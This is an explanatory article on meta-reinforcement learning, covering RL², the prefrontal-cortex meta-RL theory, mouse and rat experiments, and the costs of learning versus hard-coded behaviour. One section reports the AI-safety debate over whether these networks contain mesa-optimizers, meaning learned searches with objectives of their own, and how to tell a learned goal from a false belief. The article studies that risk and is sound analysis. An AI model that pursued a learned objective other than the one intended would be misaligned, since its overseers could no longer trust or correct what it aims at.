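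Translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's states worked very well. When the researchers put translated Bayesian states into the network, however, its outputs were sometimes noticeably wrong. They suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave a Bayesian agent with the same counts, but they may leave a network in two different states. If so, a translation can't determine from the Bayesian state which of the two the network should be in.

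The successful translation from network states to Bayesian ones is weaker evidence than it looks, because the states of untrained networks also translated well. This is probably because a large random network gives nearly every history a distinct state, from which a translator can recover almost anything, including the counts. If the counts are recoverable and the behaviour is already optimal, the outputs will also match after translation. Putting a Bayesian state into the network is a more demanding test, and there the match was only partial, perhaps in part because the method set most of the network's activity to average values. The study firmly establishes that the trained networks behave Bayes-optimally on these tasks and that their internal states contain enough information to represent the belief.

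The tasks were also small. A meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, doubted that problems with exact solutions resemble important ones. Mikulik and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. Training can fail to converge to the optimal policy even on simple tasks. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained 1,000 networks on a bandit where exploring was only slightly better than always choosing a safe arm. Some networks learned to explore, and others never tried the uncertain arm.

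### Is it surprising that a learner appears?

In 2020, people interested in AI safety argued about these results after Adam Scholl summarized an interview with Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and one of Wang's co-authors. In Scholl's account, the group had trained a recurrent network on related tasks and was surprised to find that a second learning algorithm had arisen spontaneously inside it. A memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a series of similar tasks seemed to be enough to produce it. Scholl thought this made it more likely that advanced systems would contain mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective.

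Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. An agent that cannot see which arm is better has to use its past rewards to choose well, just as a program that plays Pong has to use the ball's position. Any good policy for a task with hidden information depends on the agent's history. Reinforcement learning usually finds good policies for simple tasks, so a reader who knew this should have expected the result and learned little from it. Shah didn't object to calling the outcome a learned learning algorithm, but did object to treating it as surprising and, above all, as evidence of internal search, on which Shah thought it had almost no bearing.

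Ortega and colleagues argue that the outer objective already rewards Bayesian adaptation. How closely a particular network approaches the Bayesian optimum is an empirical question.

The linked machine supports the second part. A person could choose an arm by search, calculating Q_k for both arms by working through every possible future result and then comparing the totals. The rule "pull the arm that the tally favours" makes equally good choices at every step without considering future results. Outer training has already made the comparison across thousands of lifetimes, so the network only needs the result. An observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish the two methods.

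Scholl answered with harder cases, arguing that it was hard to imagine how the maze agent in RL² could find exits so reliably without some form of search, and that Wang and colleagues had reported choices that looked like forward planning on a two-stage decision task. Shah responded that the word "search" had become too broad. If it covers every agent that adapts quickly, then any generally intelligent system is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment on bandits can make this more or less likely. If it instead means a particular kind of internal computation, good performance doesn't show that an agent is doing it. Evan Hubinger agreed that the results were weak evidence about internal structure, even though *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on which he was first author, had cited RL² as one of the closest existing examples.

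Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, proposed separating search from control. A searcher generates options, evaluates them and picks one. A controller steers towards a result by responding to its present situation, as a thermostat does, without comparing alternatives. Demski doubted that the lack of planning makes controllers much safer, since a controller that includes a learning algorithm could adapt to new situations and behave in clever ways that nobody anticipated.

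Demski also asked how much of this adaptation was learning. A network might only be identifying the current task among those it already knows how to do. The linked learner is a clear case, since it has only two machines to tell apart. At the other extreme, a network could contain a general method for picking up regularities that no training task had shown. Demski suggested that there is a continuum between the two, because a good enough model of a very varied world has to adapt to so many patterns that it starts to look like a general learner. Demski at first called the results significant evidence of mesa-optimization and later called them only a small amount of evidence, but remained more worried than before about learned objectives.

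### Evidence from inside transformers

If behaviour can't settle whether a network searches, researchers have to examine its computations, and much recent work of this kind concerns transformers. The Bayesian account seems to apply to them too, at least for prediction. Genewein (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, reports that transformers and recurrent networks both learned to approximate known Bayes-optimal predictors for sequences whose statistics change without warning. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes earlier work that traced one such ability to induction heads, small circuits that match the current item to its earlier occurrences and use what followed. These circuits estimated how often one item leads to another, and the estimate was in effect Bayes-optimal.

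*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a mathematical proof that transformers can implement a reinforcement learning procedure that improves its own policy. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined what a trained transformer did in navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments, where it had to learn each new environment from recent experience. The transformer computed intermediate results as experience came in, stored them alongside its memories, and retrieved them when it had to decide. Neither of the two standard explanations describes this well. A model-free learner stores how much reward each action has brought in the past, and a model-based planner uses a map of the environment to look ahead from its present position.

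While it was still exploring, the agent had already done, in pieces, some of the computation that a planner would do when choosing an action. This makes it harder to give a yes-or-no answer to whether the agent searches. The finding covers one transformer on one family of tasks, but it shows that an agent can solve planning problems without implementing either of the textbook algorithms.

### Pursuing an objective without search

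An agent pursues a goal, over some range of situations, if it reliably achieves that goal when the starting point, the obstacles and the available evidence change, and if it still follows the goal when something that used to accompany the goal no longer does. This definition is based on behaviour because we could not say whether most of these fast learners pursue a goal if we first had to find a search inside them. A thermostat therefore pursues a temperature, though only over a narrow range and by one means. A bottle cap does not pursue dryness or any other goal, because it does nothing different when the bottle tips over. The maze agent in RL² meets the definition more fully than a thermostat, since it can reach targets in unfamiliar mazes.

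The definition does not specify how the agent works. It also makes every claim about a goal relative to a range of situations and a set of rival goals, such as "reach the door" and "reach something red" in the mazes with red doors.

Changing the tasks can show which of several possible goals a learner has, but the result can mislead because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. Suppose an experimenter puts the linked learner on a machine where the left arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the right arm 95%. It starts on the left, and its rule treats each win there as evidence that the right arm rarely gives a reward. If it breaks ties in favour of the left arm, it will settle there about three times in four. It is still following the rule that earns the most reward on the machines it was trained on, but it is mistaken about how this machine works. An observer who missed this might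 conclude that it cares more about the left arm than about reward.

The experimenter can tell these explanations apart by forcing the learner to pull the right arm twenty times. This will usually produce enough wins to outweigh the early results. A learner that only had a false belief will then keep choosing the right arm, while one that pursued the left arm for its own sake would go back to it.

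## The prefrontal cortex as a fast learner trained by dopamine

Brains also seem to learn from reward both slowly and quickly, and neuroscientists have had trouble explaining how the two kinds of learning fit together. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the slow kind trains the fast kind, much as outer training does in RL². In their model, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, corresponds to the recurrent network. Dopamine, a chemical some neurons use to signal to others, carries the signal that adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex.

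### Two systems for one job

The standard theory of dopamine starts from the reward prediction error. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives it as

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the animal expects in situation s, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a monkey expects juice half the time and juice counts as 1. Juice then produces an error of +0.5, and no juice an error of −0.5. If a light starts to announce the juice reliably, the positive error moves to the moment the light comes on, because that is when the expectation rises. The juice itself no longer produces an error. In the 1990s, researchers found that dopamine neurons fire in much this pattern. On the standard theory, the signal strengthens or weakens synapses (the connections between neurons) in the striatum, a region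 deep in the brain, so that actions followed by a positive error become more likely.

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex complicated this account. Neurons there encode the animal's recent choices and rewards, the current values of its options, and the choice it is about to make. These are the components of a reinforcement learning algorithm, but they appear in the neurons' activity, which changes from second to second. The brain therefore seemed to have two complete reinforcement learning systems, one based on synapses and the other on activity.

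One proposal was that dopamine handles model-free learning, which repeats actions that have been rewarded, and the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how the task works. But dopamine signals turned out to reflect knowledge of the task too, which a purely model-free system should not have.

### Three premises

Wang and colleagues start from three premises that other researchers had already proposed separately. The first is that the prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the striatum and thalamus it connects to. This network receives perceptions and information about recent actions and rewards, and it produces actions and estimates of value. The second is that a model-free learning process, in which dopamine signals the prediction error, adjusts the synapses in this network. The third is that the animal faces a series of related tasks.

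They argue that these conditions together are enough to produce a second learning algorithm, which runs in the network's activity. Dopamine learning shapes the synapses over many tasks, and the resulting activity then carries out the learning within each task. This would explain why the cortex appears to contain a whole learning algorithm, and why dopamine reflects knowledge of the task, since the expectation V in the formula comes from the trained cortex.

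The slow process in this theory is dopamine learning within one animal's life, not evolution. A network's "lifetime" corresponds to a single problem or session, and an animal meets many of these before it dies. The theory is thus a two-level model of learning inside one brain, and evolution enters only as the process that produced the brain systems that do this learning.

To test the idea, the researchers trained recurrent networks on versions of published experiments, froze the weights, and compared the results with the animal or human data. They looked for the same qualitative patterns and did not tune the networks to fit the curves. The first four simulations used networks of just 48 memory units. (A sixth, on artificially altered dopamine signals, concerns the reward input.)

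### Tracking rewards and volatility

The first simulation used a task in which monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one of them. A target became more likely to pay the longer the monkey ignored it:

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)^(n+1)

Here p₀ is the target's basic chance of giving a reward and n is the number of trials in a row that the monkey has not chosen it. A target with a basic chance of 0.1 gives a reward 19% of the time after one such trial and 47% after five, so even the poorer target is worth choosing occasionally. The monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they got from each target. The network did the same, even at reward probabilities that the researchers had left out of training. Its units also encoded the variables found in the monkeys' prefrontal neurons, including the last choice, the last reward and the current value.

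This match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any network with frozen weights that did well would have to carry information about past rewards in its activity. It is also hard to tell from recordings of this kind where an animal's learning takes place. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* (2022) describes two models of a task in which the better option occasionally changes. Rewards change synapses in one model and slowly evolving activity in the other, and both models reproduced the behaviour and the neural recordings.

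The second simulation concerned how fast to learn. A simple learner updates its estimate V of an arm's payoff after each result r by the rule

V ← V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. After a win, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 if α is 0.1, and to 0.75 if α is 0.5. A high rate suits a volatile machine, whose payoffs keep changing, while a low rate averages out the noise on a stable one. In an experiment by Timothy Behrens and colleagues, people played a two-armed bandit that was stable for part of the session and volatile for the rest, and they learned faster in the volatile part. Brain imaging showed that activity in one prefrontal region, the dorsal cingulate cortex, followed the volatility.

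Wang and colleagues trained their network on 40,000 lifetimes of 200 pulls. In stable periods the better arm stayed the same, and in volatile periods it had a 20% chance of switching on each pull. The network was not told which kind of period it was in. In the test, one half of each lifetime was stable, and in the other half the better arm switched every 25 pulls. The researchers estimated the learning rate α from the network's choices, ten pulls at a time. Like the human players, the network learned faster when the machine was volatile, so it changed its learning rate partway through a lifetime while its weights stayed frozen.

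About 37% of the network's 48 units (roughly 18) tracked the volatility. Suppressing the two that tracked it most closely lowered the network's learning rate, which suggests that such units influenced its behaviour. Earlier theories had proposed special mechanisms for adjusting the learning rate, but in this network the adjustment emerged from ordinary reward training on a distribution of tasks that required it. For this explanation to apply to people, they would need comparable experience of stable and changing conditions before entering the laboratory, which is plausible but hard to check.

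The estimated learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the rate used in outer training, 0.00005. Wang and colleagues offer this as a concrete sign that the learned algorithm differs from the one that produced it. But the ratio of the two rates has no clear meaning, because the outer rate scales the adjustments to the weights, while the estimated rate is the fraction of the distance that an estimate moves towards the latest result. The network's behaviour is better evidence, since it varied its own learning rate even though outer training used a fixed one.

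The third simulation addressed the puzzle about dopamine. In the original experiment, a target appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the monkey had to look at it. Only one side gave a reward at any time, and the rewarded side sometimes switched. Suppose the left target had been giving rewards and then gives none. A simple model-free learner lowers its estimate of the left target's value but doesn't change its estimate for the right target until it has tried that one. But the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the right target the next time it appeared, as if the monkey had inferred the switch.

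The network's prediction errors showed the same effect. It had learned that the two sides switch together, so one surprising result changed its expectation for both. However, the monkeys' dopamine response was smaller when they had only inferred the new value than when they had experienced it, while the network's prediction errors were not smaller for inferred values. Recordings from the lateral habenula, another brain region involved in reward, resembled the network more closely.

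### The two-step task

The fourth simulation used a task that psychologists designed to separate model-free from model-based choice. The agent chooses between two actions, A1 and A2. A1 leads to state S1 80% of the time and to S2 the other 20%, while A2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and on each trial there is a 2.5% chance that these reward probabilities swap.

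Trials with a rare transition distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the agent chooses A1, lands in S2 through a rare transition, and wins. A model-free agent credits the action that came before the reward, so it tends to repeat A1. A model-based agent takes into account that the reward came from S2 and that A2 leads there more often. If S2 is the good state, choosing A2 wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and choosing A1 only 26%, so the agent should switch to A2.

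| Transition | Result | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare | Win | Repeat | Switch |
| Common | No win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare | No win | Switch | Repeat |

After 10,000 lifetimes of 100 trials each, the network chose in the model-based way, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based planner (r² = 0.89). Once the researchers removed what model-based and model-free prediction errors share, the model-free errors explained essentially nothing. This resembles how rats behave on the task more than how people do. In an earlier imaging study, people showed a mixture of the two kinds of learning. The theory does not yet explain where the model-free part of that mixture comes from.

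An agent can produce the pattern in the table without planning, as Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) point out in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*. It can track which state is currently good and follow a fixed habit for each case: if S1 is good, choose A1, and if S2 is good, choose A2. Such an agent never works out where its actions lead. It resembles the linked-bandit learner, which needs only a running tally.

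A supplementary experiment with a larger network made this shortcut much harder to use. The network moved among 32 states whose connections never changed. The rewards were in new places in every lifetime, and the network received their locations as an input. There were more than a billion possible arrangements, too many to practise them all. The network had five steps to compute before making five moves, and it came close to the best possible score on arrangements that had not appeared in training. Its predictions of future reward became steadily more accurate during the five waiting steps. Model-free training can therefore produce a network that functions as a planner, at least when the map stays fixed.

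### Harlow's puzzles again

The fifth simulation was a new version of the Harlow experiment from the group's 2016 paper. It gave the network six trials per pair of pictures, as in Harlow's procedure, with 1,000 photographs for training and 1,000 others for the test. As before, the successful networks needed only one trial to learn which picture was rewarded.

A network could do well by avoiding any picture that had brought a penalty. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of network on a variant in which the wrong picture was new on every trial. After a wrong first guess, the penalized picture never came back, so the network had to remember the picture it had not chosen. It performed just as well.

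However, only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curves average only those 14. The successful networks took a median of 3,413 lifetimes to rise above chance, and another 4,875 to reach their best, while Harlow's monkeys needed only a few hundred problems. Some of this gap exists because the networks began with random weights and had to learn to see the pictures and keep facing the screen, whereas the monkeys already had working eyes, attention and memory.

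The gap matters because the theory says the slow training happens within a single lifetime. Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, reject the broader criticism that deep reinforcement learning is too slow to model human learning. Similarly, *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (2024) presents meta-learning as a remedy for the implausible amount of data deep learning needs, since a trained network brings a prior to each new task. But the network still has to acquire that prior. Outer training for the volatile bandit took eight million pulls, and an animal that started from nothing could not practise one kind of problem that often. If the theory is right, animals must either start with much of the structure in place or learn more from each experience than these networks do.

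### Separating synapses from activity in mice

The five simulations show what a network can do, but they don't test whether brains work this way. The theory predicts that changes in prefrontal synapses matter while an animal is learning how to learn, and that once the animal is an expert, it can learn from trial to trial through neural activity alone. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions in the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region just above the eyes.

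The mice licked a spout on the left or right for water. One side was more likely to give water (60% versus 10%, for example), and the probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose the better side.

In the first experiment, the researchers blocked changes in synapses with a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. The inhibitor prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections and normal firing intact. It was active for three seconds after every choice through 30 training sessions. For the first five days the treated mice performed like the controls, but from then on they lagged behind in learning to use past rewards. The same treatment had no detectable effect on mice that were already experts.

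In another experiment, the researchers silenced the region's activity in expert mice on about 13% of trials, without interfering with the synapses. On those trials, the mice largely stopped basing their choices on past rewards and fell back on a preference for one side. Synaptic changes were therefore important for learning the skill but not for using it, which required activity in the region. Jensen considers this further evidence for the prefrontal theory.

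This is the most direct support for the theory, but it leaves room for other explanations. The inhibitor slowed learning without stopping it, and it does not block every kind of synaptic change. Changes elsewhere in the brain could also have contributed. In addition, when the orbitofrontal cortex was silenced between trials, the mice recovered quickly and used their reward history again on the trials that followed. If the running record of rewards existed only as activity in this region, silencing it should have erased the record, and the mice would have had to rebuild it from new results. Their recovery suggests that other regions keep a copy, and Hattori and colleagues think the orbitofrontal cortex probably shares the work with regions that store values more stably.

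Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, followed the change in activity as it happened. They recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they searched for food in a maze with three patches. The longer a rat stayed in a patch, the less likely it was to find food there, and the patch recovered only after the rat had left. At first the rats learned from recent results, so a reward made them more likely to stay. After several days they often left a patch immediately after a reward.

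The prefrontal activity changed to match. The researchers fitted a decoder to estimate from this activity the value of leaving the current patch. Early in training, a reward on arrival lowered this value, but later the value rose despite the reward. The same event therefore came to have the opposite effect on the fast learner, as the theory would predict if slow learning had rewritten the fast learning rule. Sun and colleagues did not examine synapses, so their recordings cannot show what caused the change.

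### Is dopamine the teacher?

None of this establishes that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex. In the simulations, the outer algorithm calculates a separate adjustment for every weight by working backwards through the network's past activity. A dopamine signal broadcast to many neurons at once could not specify these separate adjustments by itself, and Hattori and colleagues describe this part of the model as nonbiological. Jensen also reports challenges to the idea that dopamine signals only errors in predicting reward, since it also responds to movement and striking events.

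Blanco-Pozo and colleagues recorded dopamine in mice performing a two-step task and confirmed that it reflects inferred values. A reward in one second-step state reduced the dopamine response to the other state on the next trial. They then used light to activate dopamine neurons when the mouse learned whether it had been rewarded. If rewards influenced the next choice through dopamine, this should have acted like an extra reward, but the next choice did not change. Inhibiting the neurons at that moment had no effect either. The stimulation itself worked, because the same pulses right after the first-step choice made the mouse more likely to repeat that choice.

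This supports half of the prefrontal theory. Rewards strongly influenced what the mice did next, and that influence didn't depend on dopamine changing synapses between trials, so neural activity is the natural candidate for the mechanism. The result fits less well with the version of the theory in simulation 6, where dopamine itself carries reward information to the cortex.

To explain their findings, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a network that differs from Wang's in how the cortex learns. Its recurrent part, representing the cortex, learned only to predict the next observation. A second part, representing the basal ganglia (which include the striatum), used dopamine-like prediction errors to learn which actions lead to reward, based on the cortex's output. With all weights frozen, this network also chose well from trial to trial. When the researchers simulated dopamine stimulation as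 changes to the second part's weights, the network reproduced the effects of the real stimulation.

The mice had already trained for weeks, so the experiment cannot show what trained their cortex. Wang and colleagues predicted that disrupting dopamine during initial training would interfere with the development of model-based choice, but neither this experiment nor those of Hattori and Sun tested that. Whether dopamine trains the cortex affects what the slow process selects for. In Wang's model, the cortex learns to track whatever helps it earn reward. In the alternative, it learns to track whatever helps it predict what happens next, including things that have never affected reward, and only the part that chooses actions learns from reward.

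## What slow training fixes and what it leaves adaptable

Outer training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward on average over the task distribution. Sometimes a fixed habit earns more than any attempt to learn, so training does not produce a learner. Lange and Sprekeler worked out when this happens, using the bandit task in which trained networks sometimes explored and sometimes never tried the uncertain arm.

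### When learning costs more than it earns

One arm of this bandit always gives a reward of 0. The other gives rewards that vary around a mean μ, which stays the same within a lifetime but differs between lifetimes. The means follow a normal distribution with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of σp. The uncertain arm is therefore usually worse, but it is fairly often better when σp is large. Within a lifetime, its rewards have a standard deviation of σl, and the larger σl is, the longer it takes to estimate μ.

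Suppose the agent tests the uncertain arm n times at the start of a lifetime of T pulls. It then forms an estimate μ̂ of the mean and spends the remaining pulls on the uncertain arm if the estimate is above zero, or on the safe arm if it is not. The best number of test pulls is

n* = argmax_n [ −n + E[ (T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0) ] ]

where argmax_n picks out the n that makes the bracket largest. The first term is the cost of testing, since each test pull loses 1 on average. The second is what the agent can expect to earn from the remaining T − n pulls.

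The simplest case has no scatter (σl = 0), so a single test pull reveals μ exactly. After that pull, the agent earns μ on every later pull if μ is positive, and 0 otherwise. For a normal distribution with an average of −1, the expected earnings per later pull are

σp φ(1/σp) − Φ(−1/σp)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−1/σp) is the chance that μ is above zero. With σp = 2 this comes to 0.396. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, the test costs 1 and brings in about 39 over the other 99 pulls, so the agent should clearly make it.

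With σp = 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in only 2.3% of lifetimes, and then usually by a small margin. The expected gain per later pull falls to 0.0042, or about 0.4 over 99 pulls. This is less than the expected loss from testing the uncertain arm, so the best policy is to ignore it. Testing it would be worthwhile only in lifetimes longer than about 236 pulls.

In the 2.3% of lifetimes where the uncertain arm is better, an agent that follows this policy misses out on an average of about 19 points per 100 pulls by ignoring it. The agent can't discover its mistake because it never pulls that arm.

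Noisy payouts are a second reason not to learn. With σp = 2 again but single payouts varying with σl = 50, the uncertain arm is still better in 31% of lifetimes. But even if the agent spent all 100 pulls on it, the average payout would typically differ from the arm's true mean by about 5, which is too much to show whether that mean is above or below zero. Knowing which arm is better would be valuable, but the agent would need more pulls than it has to find out, so the best policy is again to leave the uncertain arm alone.

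Biologists usually expect evolution to hard-code behaviours that suit nearly every member of a species. Lange and Sprekeler conclude from their analysis that evolution should also hard-code behaviours that would benefit from learning but take too long to learn. For example, an animal that had to learn from experience which predators are deadly would usually die before it could use the knowledge.

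### Learners and non-learners from the same training

The formula describes an ideal agent. To see what outer training produces, Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² networks on many combinations of σp and σl. They then tested the networks on machines where the uncertain arm was always worse, so every pull of that arm counted as exploration. Some networks explored before settling on an arm, while others always took the safe one. The boundary between the two kinds roughly matched the theoretical one and moved in the predicted direction when the lifetime changed.

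In a network that had become a learner, the hidden states settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better, while in a non-learner they settled into the same pattern either way.

Near the boundary, the 1,000 networks split into explorers and non-explorers, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies.

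The formula helps to explain the split. The table applies it to a machine with σp = 2, σl = 9 and 100 pulls.

| Test pulls | Cost | Expected earnings afterwards | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.1 | +1.1 |
| 16 | 16 | 14.6 | −1.4 |

Eight test pulls are best, but one or two are worse than none, because the agent loses reward to get information that is too weak to use. Outer training changes the weights in small steps, so a network that has stopped exploring would have to get worse before it could get better, and it tends not to start exploring again. Two networks trained on the same tasks with the same outer objective can therefore end up with different inborn behaviour, and a developer can't predict which one will result from the tasks and objective alone.

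The formula assumes that the agent chooses the number of test pulls in advance. An agent that can stop after a few bad payouts risks less, so on noisy machines exploration should be worthwhile over a somewhat wider range than the formula gives.

Lange and Sprekeler found the same dependence on lifetime in a small grid with three kinds of reward. The smallest reward was always in the same place. A medium one could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11, mostly further away. Reaching a reward sent the agent back to its starting corner, so an agent that had found a good one could return to it repeatedly. Networks trained on short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. With longer lifetimes they searched for the medium reward, and with the longest ones for the large reward. When too few steps remained to reach a distant reward, the networks trained on the longest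 lifetimes switched to the small one nearby.

The strategies did not carry over well to lifetimes of other lengths. The networks earned less reward per step the more the test lifetime differed from the one in training. A network trained on short lifetimes had learned not to search, and it still did not search when given more time.

### Weights or recent evidence

Lange and Sprekeler's tasks stayed fixed within a lifetime and varied between lifetimes by a set amount. In nature, conditions can also stay the same for many generations and then change. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) borrows a prediction for such cases from evolutionary biology. Selection should make a trait innate when conditions are stable over generations, and favour flexibility when conditions change and the individual has reliable cues to the current ones.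 Water fleas, a standard example of flexibility, grow a protective helmet and a tail spine only when they detect chemicals from predators.

The researchers tested this on small transformers that made predictions and did not act for reward. In one task, each prompt contained ten points from a sine wave, and the model had to predict another point on the same wave. The wave's height and position changed from one training step to the next by the rule

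θ_t = α θ_{t−1} + (1 − α) θ̃_t

where θ_t stands for the current height and position and θ̃_t for a fresh random draw. With α = 1 the wave never changes, and with α = 0 every step brings a new one. The researchers varied the reliability of the cues separately, by adding noise to the ten points.

The test gave the model points from a different wave than the one it was training on. A model that relied on its weights would predict the training wave, while one that learned from the prompt would predict the new wave. The results broadly matched the biological prediction. The models came to ignore the prompt almost entirely when the training wave was nearly constant, but followed it when the wave changed often and the points were accurate.

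The results of a second task only partly fit this pattern. The model saw 1,623 kinds of handwritten character, each labelled 0 or 1, and every prompt included a labelled example of the character it had to label. When these examples were always correct, the model kept copying labels from the prompt, even if the labels never changed and it could have memorized them. Biologists expect selection to remove flexibility in such stable conditions, because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that flexibility may take a transformer almost no resources to maintain, or that learning 1,623 labels is much harder than learning to copy.

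Difficulty seems to matter, at least early in training. When examples were correct 95% of the time and labels rarely changed, a model trained on all 1,623 characters began by copying. With only 100 characters, the model began by memorizing and switched to copying later. What ends up in the weights therefore depends partly on which solution the model learns first, much as it did for the 1,000 bandit networks.

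In another version of the character task, with constant labels and imperfect examples, the models first used the prompt, then gradually moved the labels into their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this to genetic assimilation, which Conrad Waddington demonstrated in fruit flies in 1953. A heat shock made some flies develop wings without a particular cross-vein. Waddington bred from those flies for generations, until some of their descendants lacked the vein even without the shock. The researchers compare what the two processes achieve and do not claim that genes and network weights work alike.

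These results suggest that a fast learner will treat as given any feature that was the same in every training task. Such a feature doesn't need to be learned within a lifetime, so outer training can build it into the weights as an assumption. This saves learning time as long as the assumption remains true.

### Sure of the wrong thing

The bandit networks of Wang and colleagues show how an assumption learned in slow training can both help and hurt. Networks trained only on linked arms with reward rates of 0.1 and 0.9 also did well on linked arms with rates not used in training, but they did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent arms.

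An extreme case shows how a learner can fail to notice the problem. Suppose an ideal agent has trained only on machines where one arm pays 25% of the time and the other 75%. It then plays a machine whose arms pay 60% and 90%, and tries the 60% arm first. Each win triples the agent's odds that this is the 75% arm, and each loss divides them by three. After six wins and four losses, the odds are 3², or 9 to 1. After thirty wins and twenty losses, they are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

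The agent stays on the 60% arm and earns about 60 over 100 pulls, when the other arm would have earned about 90. Early losses can prevent this by moving the agent to the other arm before it becomes confident. If the agent begins on the 60% arm and breaks ties in its favor, it will settle there permanently in about 36% of long lifetimes.

More experience doesn't help an agent that has settled. Sixty wins in 100 pulls would be very unusual for an arm that pays 75% of the time, and a statistician would start to doubt the assumption. But this agent considers only two possibilities, 75% and 25%, and sixty wins fit 75% far better, so every further batch of results makes it more certain. An agent trained on independent arms would have tried the second arm a few times, because nothing in its training linked one arm's results to the other.

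The failure comes from a false belief, not from competently pursuing a wrong goal. The same was true of the linked learner on arms that gave rewards 80% and 95% of the time.

How much does a wrong prior cost in general? Over a very long lifetime, a Bayesian learner usually recovers as long as its prior gives the true task some probability, however small. Theorists call this a "grain of truth". The agent above lacks even that, since its prior gives the 60/90 machine a probability of exactly zero. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied short lifetimes, where a grain of truth is little help. They proved that when average payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

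2H²ε

in expected reward over H pulls, compared with Thompson sampling with the right prior. Here ε is the total variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tasks. If ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 over 10 pulls and at most 20 over 100. The square appears because a wrong belief affects later choices, which in turn affect what the learner finds out. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that for some priors the loss really does grow this fast, up to a constant factor.

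The theorem's bound is useful when errors are small. When the training and test tasks have nothing in common, ε is 1 and the bound exceeds the total available reward, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem applies to Thompson sampling and some related algorithms, but a trained network only approximates a Bayesian learner. Experiments are needed to determine how such networks perform under larger changes.

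### Frozen weights outside the training range

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran such an experiment on the small agents of the time. They trained agents on one range of tasks and tested them on tasks entirely outside it. The score was

(R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained)

where each R is the total reward that an agent earns on the new task. R_adapted belongs to the meta-trained agent after it has adapted, R_untrained to a network with random weights, and R_scratch to a network trained on the new task from the beginning. A score of 0 therefore means that the agent does no better than an untrained network, and 1 means that it matches training from scratch.

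The first kind of shift used a simple navigation task in which the agent started at the centre of a circle and had to reach an unknown goal on the edge. The training goals all lay in one quarter of the circle, and the test goals lay in another. The second shift was the same, except that the agent was rewarded only near the goal. In the third, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah had to run at speeds outside its training range. The fourth changed the half-cheetah's task from matching a set speed to running as far as possible forwards or backwards. The last moved agents between the half-cheetah and a robot with a different body, the ant.

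The researchers tested RL² with frozen weights and again with weights that ordinary training could change on the new task. They did the same with VariBAD, the agent by Zintgraf and colleagues that forms an explicit belief about its task. MAML always adapts by changing its weights.

| Shift | RL², frozen | RL², updated | VariBAD, frozen | VariBAD, updated | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New quarter of the circle | −0.49 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
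| New quarter, reward only near goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| New running speeds | 0.00 | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| From set speed to running direction | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Between half-cheetah and ant | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

With its weights frozen, RL² barely adapted. On the first shift it did much worse than an untrained network, probably because it headed for the part of the circle where goals used to be. An agent that goes to the side opposite the goal is two radii away from it, while one that stays at the centre is only one radius away. RL² could have used the reward to correct itself, since the reward indicated its distance from the goal at every step, but outer training had never required it to search other parts of the circle.

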